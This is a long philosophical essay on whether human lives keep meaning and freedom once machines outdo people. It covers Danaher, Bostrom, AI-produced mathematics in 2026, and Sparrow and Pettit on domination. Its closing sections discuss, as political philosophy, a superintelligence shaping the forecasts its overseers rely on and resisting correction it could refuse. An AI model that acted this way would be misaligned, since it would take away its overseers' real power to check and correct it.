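Danaher first proposed integrating people with the technology that gets results, through brain-computer interfaces and similar devices, so that they could go on discovering truths and helping others. In his 2019 essay, he gives two reasons for losing confidence in this remedy. The devices might come too late or never, and if they did work, people who could compete with machines might end up back in the jobs he wants them to escape. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he also worries that the devices could be medically unsafe and that people could become slaves to the technology inside them.

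The transhumanists who prefer human control can largely ignore Danaher's worry about going back to work. He calls integration conservative because it preserves the ways people already find meaning, which is what these transhumanists want from it. They could enhance themselves and still reform employment. But the uncertainty is a problem for them, as it is for Buterin.

Danaher therefore recommends withdrawing into games, along with family and friendship. He takes the idea from Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) retells Aesop's fable with the idle grasshopper as its hero. Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants her ball to end up in the hole, which Suits calls the prelusory goal because she can describe it without mentioning golf. She could carry the ball there by hand, but the constitutive rules require her to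 use a club. She accepts those rules because they make the game possible, and Suits calls this the lusory attitude.

Suits then imagined a utopia where machines provide every good on demand and people already have all the knowledge they want. He argued that games would be the only thing left to do. A man there who builds his own house when he could have one at once has chosen an inefficient method for the sake of the activity. So has a scientist who refuses to look up the answer. By this standard, our mathematician starts playing a game when she knows a published proof exists and avoids it because she would enjoy the difficulty.

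Thomas Hurka gave the best-known defence of such a life in "Games and the Good" (2006). He agrees that the prelusory goal is usually worthless, since it doesn't matter whether a ball is in a hole. The value comes from the difficulty of getting it there. Hurka thinks difficult activities are good partly because they are complex. A chess player, for example, has to fit many small aims into a larger plan. He also thinks it is good to love what is good, so playing a game because it is hard is a second good. But he grants that when two activities are equally difficult, the one that also produces something valuable is better.

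So Hurka only partly supports Danaher. He gives people in a machine-run society a reason to play games, but he also implies that they would lose the better kind of achievement. The meaning objection can still hold, because its claim is that people would lose something important, and Hurka agrees.

Danaher adds his own condition that the game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose and the players know it. He wants to exclude religion, because people take it seriously, and pointless office jobs, because losing one can leave someone destitute. He insists that much of what happens in a game is still real, including the skills, the friendships and the disappointment of losing. Chess, sport and making furniture by hand would count as games, as well as computer games.

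His main argument for games is based on craft. A skilled furniture-maker can live well by dedicating herself to doing the job properly. Commercial pressure often spoils this by pushing her to work faster and more cheaply, and a world of games would remove that pressure. But usefulness can also improve a craft. If nobody used her chairs, she would lose one of her best ways of finding out whether they were any good. Games test skill in other ways, such as against an opponent or a clock, so they suit chess players better than furniture-makers.

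Danaher also argues that idle people are freer, because they no longer have to please employers or customers. That is a reason to welcome the end of work, but it doesn't favour games over gardening or doing nothing. Idle people would also depend on the machines instead of on employers.

### What games leave out

Yudkowsky complained that the Culture's games were very complicated but had no lasting consequences. Danaher can't deny this, because it follows from his condition that games must be trivial. He replies that human good comes in many forms that are hard to rank, and that a world where people only played games would have to have ended poverty and suffering. The second reply shows that such a world would be very good, but not that playing games would be a good way to live in it.

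*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, a 2023 reply to Danaher in *AI and Ethics*, accepts the achievement gap and adds a "striving gap". Some philosophers think meaning comes from aiming at something valuable, whether or not you succeed. The paper argues that this view doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can rationally aim to contribute something she knows machines will provide anyway. Our mathematician can't sensibly try to give the world a proof it already has, though she can still try to find one for herself.

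The reply also argues that games can't supply what is missing. If Danaher's players know that nothing valuable depends on their game, they still lack the same thing as before. In the reply's example, the gods let Sisyphus finish, so the stone stays at the top after rolling down a million times. He now has a goal and an unnecessary obstacle, as a game requires, but his task seems hardly more meaningful than before.

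This example is unfair to Suits, because a game must be voluntary and the gods are still forcing Sisyphus to roll the stone. A volunteer would be a better test, but even his task would lack the complexity that Hurka values, since he would do the same thing a million times. Someone who chose to spend twenty years finding a route up an unclimbed cliff seems much more like a person with a meaningful pursuit, even though there is nothing valuable at the top. The reply is right that games don't restore a person's contribution to the world, but it doesn't show that they add no meaning at all.

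The reply proposes that people share out part-time jobs in care, teaching and therapy, and that in their free time they could find meaning in understanding science and art that others had made. It assumes machines can't fully take over these jobs because they have no feelings, but that may turn out to be false. The proposal may also depend on what the people receiving care want, since some might prefer a patient machine to a tired nurse.

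The second part is more promising than the reply suggests. The reply presents understanding as a more passive source of meaning than achievement, but understanding can itself be an achievement. Someone who spends two years working through a machine's proof until she sees why every step is there has competently done something difficult. The result is her own understanding, which no machine can have for her. This kind of achievement would still be available if machines had proved every theorem. Machines might even produce more for people to understand than mathematicians do now.

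Hauskeller goes further and says that a person needn't achieve anything to have a meaningful life. He argues that a wonderful book can add meaning to its reader's life as well as its author's. He finds meaning in walking through landscapes he didn't design, and sees no reason why people couldn't find it in what their machines have made. He also points out that most people today don't solve humanity's most pressing problems, yet their lives can be meaningful. Danaher could answer that most people still contribute something to someone, if only by doing a useful job well, so their lives don't show that a life without any contribution can be meaningful. Hauskeller's point about the book doesn't depend on what ordinary lives are like today, and it challenges the meaning premise directly.

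He is less convincing when he says that people would cope with the right frame of mind, as most people do when they retire. Retired people can look back on what they did, and many still have grandchildren to mind and committees to run. Someone born into a machine-run society would have no working life to look back on.

### Keeping the machines out

A society could also preserve achievement by refusing to use its machines. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) ask whether we should insulate people from AI so that they can keep finding self-esteem and meaning in their jobs. Refusing to deploy the machines that would replace us would not be enough, they think. Workers would know that they counted as contributing members of society only because a policy kept the machines away, which would undermine their self-esteem. Insulating people further, they think,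 would be unfeasible and would deprive them of too many of AI's benefits. They propose instead that people find self-esteem in play and in striving for excellence alongside machines.

Their argument seems right about self-esteem but doesn't settle whether the work is meaningful. If a country bans surgical robots, its surgeons really do save lives, because without them the patients would die. A surgeon might feel worse about her job if she knew about the ban, but each operation would still matter to the patient. The more serious objection to the ban is that some patients would die whom the robots could have saved.

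Suits described this temptation in 1978. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of how utopia falls. The people who build houses and do science there decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the ones computers supply and that old scientific problems need solving again. They begin to call the computers enemies of humanity and outlaw their use. Eventually, everyone believes the carpentry and the science are necessary for survival.

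A critic could say the same of people who insist on governing themselves when a machine would govern better. They would be choosing a less efficient method for the sake of the activity, which would make government a dangerous game, because bad decisions would hurt people who hadn't agreed to play. The criticism applies to supporters of human control who want to keep the decisions mainly because making them is challenging and absorbing. Other supporters want human control so that no one has unchecked power over them. They don't have the lusory attitude, since they would accept an easier way of governing as long as it left them free.

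## Meaning without being needed

Danaher's game-players can only get better by practising. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that technology has removed even this need. In this world, people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, no practical purpose requires human effort, and people can reshape their own nature as they like. Bostrom asks what the point of their lives would be.

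Bostrom accepts something very close to the redundancy premise and is still optimistic about these people's lives. If he is right, the meaning objection goes wrong in its meaning premise or its weight premise.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of all jobs "shallow redundancy". According to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers this a fairly superficial problem that people could solve with a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy conversation, nature, sport, the arts and spiritual life. Bostrom also discusses historical precedents for such a culture.

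"Deep redundancy" extends to leisure. A man without a job can still go running to stay fit and take lessons to learn Italian. In deep redundancy, tiny robots could train his body while he slept, and a machine could edit his brain so that he woke up speaking Italian. He could still run and study, but he would have lost his main reasons for doing so. Arena Magazine's reviewer adds shopping as an example, and explains that Bostrom thinks many activities we value for their own sake are largely means to something else. If a pill did as much for their bodies as the gym, many people would probably stop going, though fewer would give up dancing.

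Deep redundancy might come long after shallow redundancy. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that to put a skill directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read billions or trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging the person's other knowledge or personality. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this. Until then, people would have to learn by reading, thinking and talking, so they might have no jobs for a long time but still need effort to improve themselves.

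The post-instrumental condition concerns how useful people's efforts are, not who gives the orders. Robin Hanson, reviewing Bostrom's book on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes its people as having full and permanent control of AI that does everything better than they can, yet they still face deep redundancy. This is a problem for the transhumanists who prefer human control, because very capable machines may make people redundant whoever commands them. Human control would preserve one kind of useful effort, deciding what the machines should do, but billions of people would have to share it.

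### Bliss that feels meaningful

Bostrom's first answer to redundancy is pleasure, which requires no effort. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss this too quickly. Artificial pleasure sounds squalid because the nearest things we have are drugs and pornography. A better version could let a woman feel the joy of her first child's birth while walking through a wood at sunrise, and something quite different in the afternoon. Alexander adds that the machines could also produce the feeling of meaning, since people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives.

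The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, would welcome this. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argued that biotechnology should abolish suffering and replace it with lifelong bliss of varying intensity. He expects bliss to bring its own sense of meaning, because severely depressed people often find everything pointless, while very happy people tend to find a great deal worth doing. He would increase people's motivation along with their happiness, so he doesn't expect them to lie about in a stupor.

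The usual reply is that a person can feel significant without being significant. The American doctor and writer Oliver Wendell Holmes once inhaled ether and became convinced that he had grasped the truth behind everything. He wrote it down, and when he recovered he read, "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout." He had felt significance about as strongly as anyone can, but he had discovered nothing.

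Pearce could answer that Holmes had a false belief as well as a feeling, and that blissful people needn't believe anything false. A woman who used to delight in her friends once a month and now delights in them every day isn't mistaken about them. Wolf thinks meaning comes from actively loving things worthy of love, so bliss could increase the woman's love for worthy friends, but it couldn't make a worthless activity worthwhile. Taylor's contented Sisyphus has roughly what Pearce recommends, and Wolf would not readily call that Sisyphus's life meaningful.

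Bliss also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to make a difference. Treatment might remove that wish, but Huxley's Controllers dealt with discontent in a similar way.

### Experiences, purposes and promises

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. Alexander ranks the answers by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to artificial bliss could instead spend her time on rich experiences such as art and science. Machines could give her a great critic's discernment and make art far beyond anything people can appreciate today.

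A person who lived long enough might run out of art that interested her. Bostrom isn't sure whether this would happen within a billion years, but he thinks some pleasures renew themselves. He suggests that her 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. Nobody needs her to drink tea or read books, so this answer doesn't depend on human effort being needed.

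People who want effort and the chance of failure could set themselves purposes such as climbing Everest, which Bostrom includes under "artificial purpose". The machines could also design challenges to suit each person's abilities. Such a purpose makes effort necessary in one sense, because a climber who takes a helicopter hasn't climbed the mountain. But nobody else is worse off if she stays at home, as with Danaher's games.

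Other people can give someone a purpose that does affect someone else. Alexander describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alters her own brain if she can't keep the pledge otherwise. The climb then makes a difference, because she will be miserable if he gives up. She also does him a favour by giving him a purpose. Alexander calls this a little gimmicky, and I expect most climbers would think she could have helped more by staying cheerful.

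A World Cup football team is a more natural example. Millions of supporters will be happy or miserable depending on how it plays, and they didn't start caring in order to give the players something to do. A machine that played better wouldn't satisfy them, because they want their own team to win. The players' efforts therefore matter to other people even when the game has no practical use.

The last answer is to honour traditions and commitments. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for someone else. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, a machine's perfect record of her life would not fulfil that hope. Likewise, only the person who made a promise can keep it. These commitments restore a real need for a particular person's effort without anyone having to invent a hardship. But they are mostly small, and someone who doubts that the dead can benefit from anything may not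 think the grandmother's wish gives her descendants much to live for.

Bostrom also briefly mentions zones where the machines would not step in, and Alexander likes this idea best. A climber who fell into a crevasse there might die. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber changes his mind and cries for help, and whether zones with no way to call off the danger should be legal. He notes that people would have to settle such questions through politics, which could be a source of meaning too. That source of meaning would depend on people keeping control, because their debates would have no effect if the machines decided the answer.

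### What his reviewers found missing

Hammerton mainly criticizes Bostrom for not saying how to weigh meaning against other goods. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but he gives no account of how much pleasure it would take. Without one, he can't refute the weight premise, but the transhumanists who prefer human control can't establish it either.

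Alexander doubts that some of Bostrom's purposes would survive in a world where everything was understood. If a computer could predict from a man's genes and training exactly how much he would lift in two years, people might lose interest in weightlifting competitions. If people became clever enough to work out which religion was true, going to church might feel like a chore. He also wishes Bostrom had written a story set in deep utopia, because he isn't sure he could write one himself about lives that readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. The difficulty of writing such a story is weak evidence that those lives would lack happiness or meaning, for the reasons Banks gave about novels and utopias.

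Hanson objects that Bostrom asks what people much like himself would want. Bostrom's book has little about honour, victory over enemies or having countless descendants, which many people in the past cared about more than art appreciation. Hanson thinks future values will be stranger still. This makes any list of future purposes uncertain, including one written by supporters of human control. Hanson also quotes a reviewer who complains that Bostrom leaves his main question unanswered.

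### Testing the words "only if"

Hammerton reports that Bostrom challenges Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, on which a fully meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her, and he develops a theory on which that can be enough. His question also challenges the meaning premise, that a life has meaning *only if* the person's own efforts affect how things that matter turn out.

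To refute the "only if" in the premise, a critic needs an example of a life that has meaning even though the person's efforts change nothing important. Many of the cases people mention don't qualify, because the person's efforts still change something. The table shows which of the things that make the premise appealing are still present in four common cases.

| Case | Effort | Difference to something that matters | Self-direction |
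|---|---|---|---|
| Love and friendship | Some, such as listening and forgiving | Yes, to the friend | Yes |
| Contemplation | Often a great deal | Perhaps only to the person herself | Yes |
| Parenthood | A great deal | Yes today, but less clear if a robot could do better | Partly, because the child's needs fill the day |
| Work by people who aren't the best | Yes | Yes, if the best can't do it all | Varies with the job |

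Two old friends who have lunch every week would miss each other even if a machine were wittier and more patient than either of them, much as people in the Culture would miss an attentive aunt. So their friendship satisfies the meaning premise but counts against the redundancy premise.

A harder case for the meaning premise is a woman close to death who can no longer speak or move. She knows her family is in the room, and she loves them. Her last days seem to have meaning, although she can do nothing for anyone. A defender of the premise could say that those days get their meaning from everything she did for her family earlier. That is plausible for her, but much less so for someone who had been as ill since birth and loved her family just as much.

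Love is a problem for the meaning objection. If love makes a difference that machines can't make, the redundancy premise is false, and if it gives a life meaning without making a difference, the meaning premise is false. A defender could reply that friendships are too small to count among the "things that matter", but that would imply that most people alive today lack meaning too.

Contemplation is a better counterexample to the premise that a meaningful life must affect something that matters. An amateur astronomer who studies distant galaxies for forty years has no effect on them, and if she never tells anyone what she has learned, her study affects only her own mind. If that counts as affecting something that matters, people in a machine-run society can also satisfy the premise by studying. If it doesn't, we must either reject the premise or call her forty years of study meaningless, which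 most people would hesitate to do.

But she does choose what to study and put in effort, and deep redundancy would make the effort optional. A machine could give her the understanding overnight. She would still have to appreciate the subject herself, and she might prefer to learn slowly. Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might want to save some mysteries for later, as they might save a rare bottle of champagne.

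Parenthood is a harder case for Bostrom. Lederman recounts his argument that parents who loved their children might let a robot raise them, because it could teach them better and would never lose its temper. On this argument, parents who insisted on doing it themselves would be selfish. Lederman isn't convinced, because much of what parents do is small, and the value of people looking after one another might outweigh the harm of doing it a bit worse than a robot. That seems right about bedtime stories but less so about choosing treatment for a sick child.

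In his interview with Bi, Bostrom gives parents more hope, saying that relationships are among the likelier places for purpose to survive. If a perfect copy replaced a mother and nobody noticed, something of value would still be lost, because her relationship with her child would have ended. This argument supports a mother whose child already knows her, but it doesn't show that she should raise a child who hasn't yet been born, since that child could form a first attachment to the robot. If people live for a thousand years, a parent who spends twenty of them raising a child will also have the other 98 per cent of her life to fill.

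### Work by people who aren't the best

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that a task doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them much. He enjoys getting faster at cycling up a mountain even though other people are far faster. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a very difficult unpaid project.

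Amodei's argument works well for cycling, whose value doesn't depend on anyone needing it. It is weaker for a village doctor, because of the difference Yudkowsky saw between human experts and a superintelligence. Better doctors are too busy to treat all her patients, but a superintelligence could treat them all. Amodei recognises that people today can still contribute economically when others are better at their jobs, but he doesn't claim that this would continue. So he gives good reasons to think the doctor could find meaning outside medicine, but not to think her medical work would keep its current meaning.

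In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Amodei repeated that purpose doesn't depend on being the best, and said that people can find it in stories and projects they love. He added that society would have to stop tying self-worth to producing economic value, and might handle this badly. He also had a worry about self-direction rather than usefulness. If an AI watched someone constantly and told her what to do and say, her life might go well, but she would have no freedom or pride in her accomplishments.

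Lederman quotes another of Amodei's comparisons, that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting. They would have been wrong, but the people who gave up hunting took up farming, and their families needed the crops. The comparison shows that people can find new sources of meaning, but not that they can do so when nobody needs the new activity either.

### What mathematicians stand to lose

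Mathematics is an early test of these arguments, because AI has begun to do work that mathematicians train for years to do. When Lederman wrote about the loss of discovery in August 2025, this was still mostly a prediction. He cited Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, who expected AI to be assisting working mathematicians within about two years.

Lederman looked for earlier losses to compare with the one he feared. William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician, spent years calculating tables by hand, work that a machine could do in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. He found a closer match in the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for every stage of preparing chestnuts. Even the old people there don't want to return to a time when they couldn't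 be sure of a meal. Lederman concludes that someone can reasonably grieve for a loss while thinking the change was for the better.

His deeper fear is that machines' work will become as incomprehensible to us as ours is to a cockroach. He doesn't consider himself a star philosopher, but he understands enough of what people are discovering to feel part of a joint effort. He can find meaning in this without making much difference himself, as long as he can follow what is going on. He could lose this source of meaning even if the machines served humanity entirely.

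### How far anyone has checked the new proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its commercial service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced publishable results on fewer than one in ten.

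Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland is mainly worried about the rest, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

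Lean checks that a conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. They had more confidence in one of the most striking results, about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone outside the company had repeated the check.

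A mismatch had already turned up in OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. So a reader could study the paper without learning why the checked proof works.

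### Whether solved problems leave people more to do

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that mathematicians will still have plenty to do. He is replying to his colleague Gregory Conti, who fears that AI will take away people's reasons to strive, and the argument is also relevant to Lederman's worry about discovery. Klainerman thinks Conti wrongly assumes that machines could use up everything worth doing. Solving a problem can reveal unexpected connections and raise questions that nobody could have asked before.

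Klainerman also thinks that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained which equations such formulas can solve by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but they use Galois's theory throughout their subject. Klainerman's work on black holes includes a proof of well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows why the result is true. He would be glad for AI to do more of the proving so that he could spend his time on concepts.

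Solving problems seems to raise new ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that a result its model found in May, about distances between points, has already inspired further work. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up to the zeta function result within days. But four of the papers that use it are in OpenAI's own collection, so the machine had already begun answering the new questions. An endless supply of questions helps mathematicians only if the machine leaves some unanswered.

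Klainerman would reply that people must still decide which questions matter. That may not remain true either. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the problems were too specialised or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would surpass people at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls this irresponsible, partly because of its effect on young mathematicians, but that effect has no bearing on whether the prediction is true.

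His better argument is that present systems pursue goals people give them, and that nobody has explained how this could produce a new theory on the scale of calculus. The evidence so far is mixed. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a later proof, about the equations behind much of particle physics, built on methods a mathematician developed in the 1980s. But *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, from the Czech technology site Root.cz, notes that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and infers that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving separate problems.

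If Klainerman is right, the redundancy premise is false for mathematics, at least for now. If Tsimerman is right, mathematicians will mainly be left to understand what machines have found, much like amateur astronomers. Lederman thinks some truths are good to understand even if someone else discovered them first, but he takes little comfort from this because he trained to produce knowledge.

Human understanding is already falling behind. The five physicists who vetted the particle physics proof were satisfied that the computer had checked the right statement, but according to Mint they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October papers "AI slop". The situation is a little like Lederman's cockroach, though some of the difficulty comes from bad writing. OpenAI has promised to explain future results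 better and to fund workshops on understanding them.

Mathematicians disagree about how much they have lost. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medallist, said the October release had "annihilated" his field, while Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed a new era. Klainerman shares some of the optimism but worries about how mathematicians will train. Doctoral students usually begin by working through other people's results and extending them, and they can now ask AI to do much of this. If they do, fewer people in thirty years may be able to ask the new questions he is counting on, or to follow the answers.

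## Whether kindly kept people are free

People who dislike the thought of living as a machine's pets may be worried about being useless or about having an owner, and they often don't separate the two worries. The meaning objection is about uselessness. The freedom objection is that people in a machine-run society would be unfree however well the machines treated them, and that a human-controlled future is better for that reason. Either problem can occur without the other. A machine that solves a mathematician's problems leaves her with less to do but does not become her master, while a kind master might leave her all the mathematics she wanted.

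### A slave with a kind master

The freedom objection relies on an account of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to develop. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces this account to the Roman word *dominatio*, which meant the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will.

Suppose a slave has a kindly master who lets him choose his work, his friends and his meals. Isaiah Berlin held that people are free when nobody interferes with their options, and on that view the slave has a good deal of freedom. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that the slave has none, because he can do as he likes only while his master wants him to. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one. He calls this freedom non-domination, and argues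 that an employee also lacks it if her boss can fire her at will, even if the boss never would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two more cases that favour Pettit. A slave who learns to read his master's moods will suffer less interference every year, yet it seems wrong to say that he is becoming freer. A colony that its empire mostly ignored might win independence and then pass more laws than the empire ever did. On Berlin's view, its people would then be less free than they were under the empire.

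The colony is the closer parallel to a machine-run society because it concerns a whole people's control over its affairs. A defender of machine rule could reply that the colonists have gained self-government, which is good but different from freedom. That reply is harder to make about the slave, who has virtually no freedom despite facing very little interference.

Some critics say that non-domination is just another name for secure non-interference, an objection made at least as early as 1785 by William Paley. If they are right, a machine that was certain to stay kind would leave people as free as anyone could be. Pettit and his allies answer that someone with a very good-natured master still has a master. They want to limit the master's power. The old "mirror for princes" books tried instead to make rulers better people, and much research on making AI friendly has the same aim.

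If a machine had a one in a million chance of ever turning on its people, and an elected government had a one in ten chance of becoming a tyranny within a century, someone who cared only about security from interference should choose the machine. Pettit would say that the voters are freer while their democracy lasts.

### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in "Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master" (2023) that this would be slavery even under the best owners. He uses Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make.

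A superintelligence would have the power to interfere. Sparrow takes this premise from the people who worry most about AI, who want to make it friendly because they doubt anyone could stop an unfriendly one. It could also ignore people's interests when it interfered, because nothing outside the machine would force it to consider them. Its power would be "arbitrary" if the people affected had no control over it, even if the machine had an excellent reason for everything it did.

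Benevolence removes neither condition. A benevolent machine is less likely to use its power badly, but it has just as much power. For this reason, Sparrow thinks the pets of kind owners are still pets. A dog with the run of the house can sleep on the sofa only because its owner doesn't mind, and the owner could change the rule tomorrow.

Sparrow argues that a government has to do more than listen to its citizens. They must also be able to check it when it fails to convince them and, in the last resort, to overthrow it. A machine might ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a good civil service does, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence that resisted.

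He also considers a machine that would never want to harm anyone. He says people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine that *could not* act against humanity's interests would leave people free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and he fears that a machine with a permanently fixed idea of our interests might be wrong about them.

Sparrow's last argument uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which says that free people can look one another in the eye without having good reason for fear or deference because of the other's power. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners. Trusting it instead, as many people might, would not be enough to pass the test. Even a slave who is too cheerful to worry fails Pettit's version, because it depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid or deferential, whether or not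 they feel that way.

Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt AI research if that research might lead to superintelligence. He allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become a machine's pets, but he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat.

### Luck's comparison with God

Morgan Luck, an Australian philosopher, doubts that this kind of domination would be so bad. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument roughly as follows:

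1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then applies Sparrow's argument to God. God's goodness wouldn't reduce God's power, people couldn't overthrow God, and they couldn't look God in the eye as equals. Sparrow had wondered whether a machine that couldn't want certain things would be an agent. But a perfectly good God couldn't want to do evil, and believers don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. So if Sparrow is right about friendly machines, we should also hope that there is no God. People who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe it, must reject one of the premises.

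Luck says he will concentrate on premise 3, which he tests by comparing the machine with God. But he finds that any of Sparrow's reasons that apply to the machine also apply to God, and he ends by revising premise 1. He thinks people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something could still dominate them for the right reasons.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, technology makes humanity decadent, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the superintelligence can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate sentient life everywhere. In the second, it can act against those interests, and it stops the attacks. He thinks the second future is better, even though the machine dominates humanity.

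The second future is surely better, but this doesn't show that people should want less freedom. In the first future, humans dominate every species they leave alive. Someone who wants non-domination for everyone, aliens included, could prefer the second future for the sake of freedom. The example is also about harm to others, so it gives little support for letting a machine overrule people for their own good.

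Sparrow could reply that Luck has conceded the main point, since Luck agrees that people would be less free under a friendly superintelligence and disputes only how much that matters. But if Premise 1 means that freedom is one of the things worth wanting, the argument shows only that a friendly superintelligence would be bad in one respect. To conclude that people should do without one, Sparrow also needs to claim that the loss of freedom outweighs the gains. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Pettit's followers still have to explain how much non-domination counts against other goods.

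Sparrow could also point out that people don't decide whether God exists, but they would decide whether to build a machine ruler. The God in Luck's comparison is good by definition, while a machine would be good only if its engineers succeeded. Luck accepts much of this, since he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power. His comparison also has no force against someone who would rather there were no God.

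Luck adds that parents dominate their children and that we don't want to abolish this. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would lose adequate care and intimacy if parents had no such power. But Gheaus thinks parents should adopt the least dominating arrangement that still provides both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that children's rights improved family life by reducing parents' arbitrary power. By the same reasoning, people should want as many checks on a superintelligence as are compatible with the good it does. Children also grow up, whereas people might live under a machine for as long as it lasted. Luck doesn't argue that adults are like children.

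### Vetoes, exits and limits

Pettit's views on government suggest what it would take to live alongside such a machine without having it as a master. Any state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another is strong enough to dominate them. Pettit thinks citizens can prevent this if they share control of the state equally, through constitutional limits, elections, and the ability to challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. A citizen who loses out from a decision can then put it down to tough luck, because the system wasn't rigged against her. Someone ruled by a kind machine might also believe it meant her no harm, but she would have no share in controlling it.

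Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a formal power to overrule a superintelligence, such as a veto, gives people little control if they can't use it in practice. Legislators can rein in a central bank because they understand enough to judge its performance, and they sometimes change its mandate. A superintelligence, however, could anticipate and shape the figures people used to judge it. A city council that could veto any of the machine's plans but got all its forecasts from the machine would mostly veto the plans those forecasts made look bad. Councils might also give up their powers willingly, handing over one task after another because the machine did each one better.

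Rost asks why a superintelligence would accept correction it could resist. It might value being correctable, or it might decide that keeping people's trust helped it to govern. Either way, people would depend on it not changing its mind, and by Pettit's standard they would still have a master, though a gentler one. The domination would end if the machine were built so that it could not resist, but nobody has shown how to do that with such a capable machine. It would also end if the machine were too weak to resist, but then it would hardly be the superintelligence that worries Sparrow.

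Perhaps this standard is too strict. An army could overthrow almost any elected government, and the main reason it doesn't is that its soldiers don't want to. If freedom can never depend on goodwill, hardly anyone has ever been free. A follower of Pettit could answer that an army's power is divided among thousands of people, who would have to persuade one another to rebel and whose families would live under the result. A single machine could stop treating people well without persuading anyone. Several machines that had to agree before acting would be more like an army, but copies of one program might all change together.

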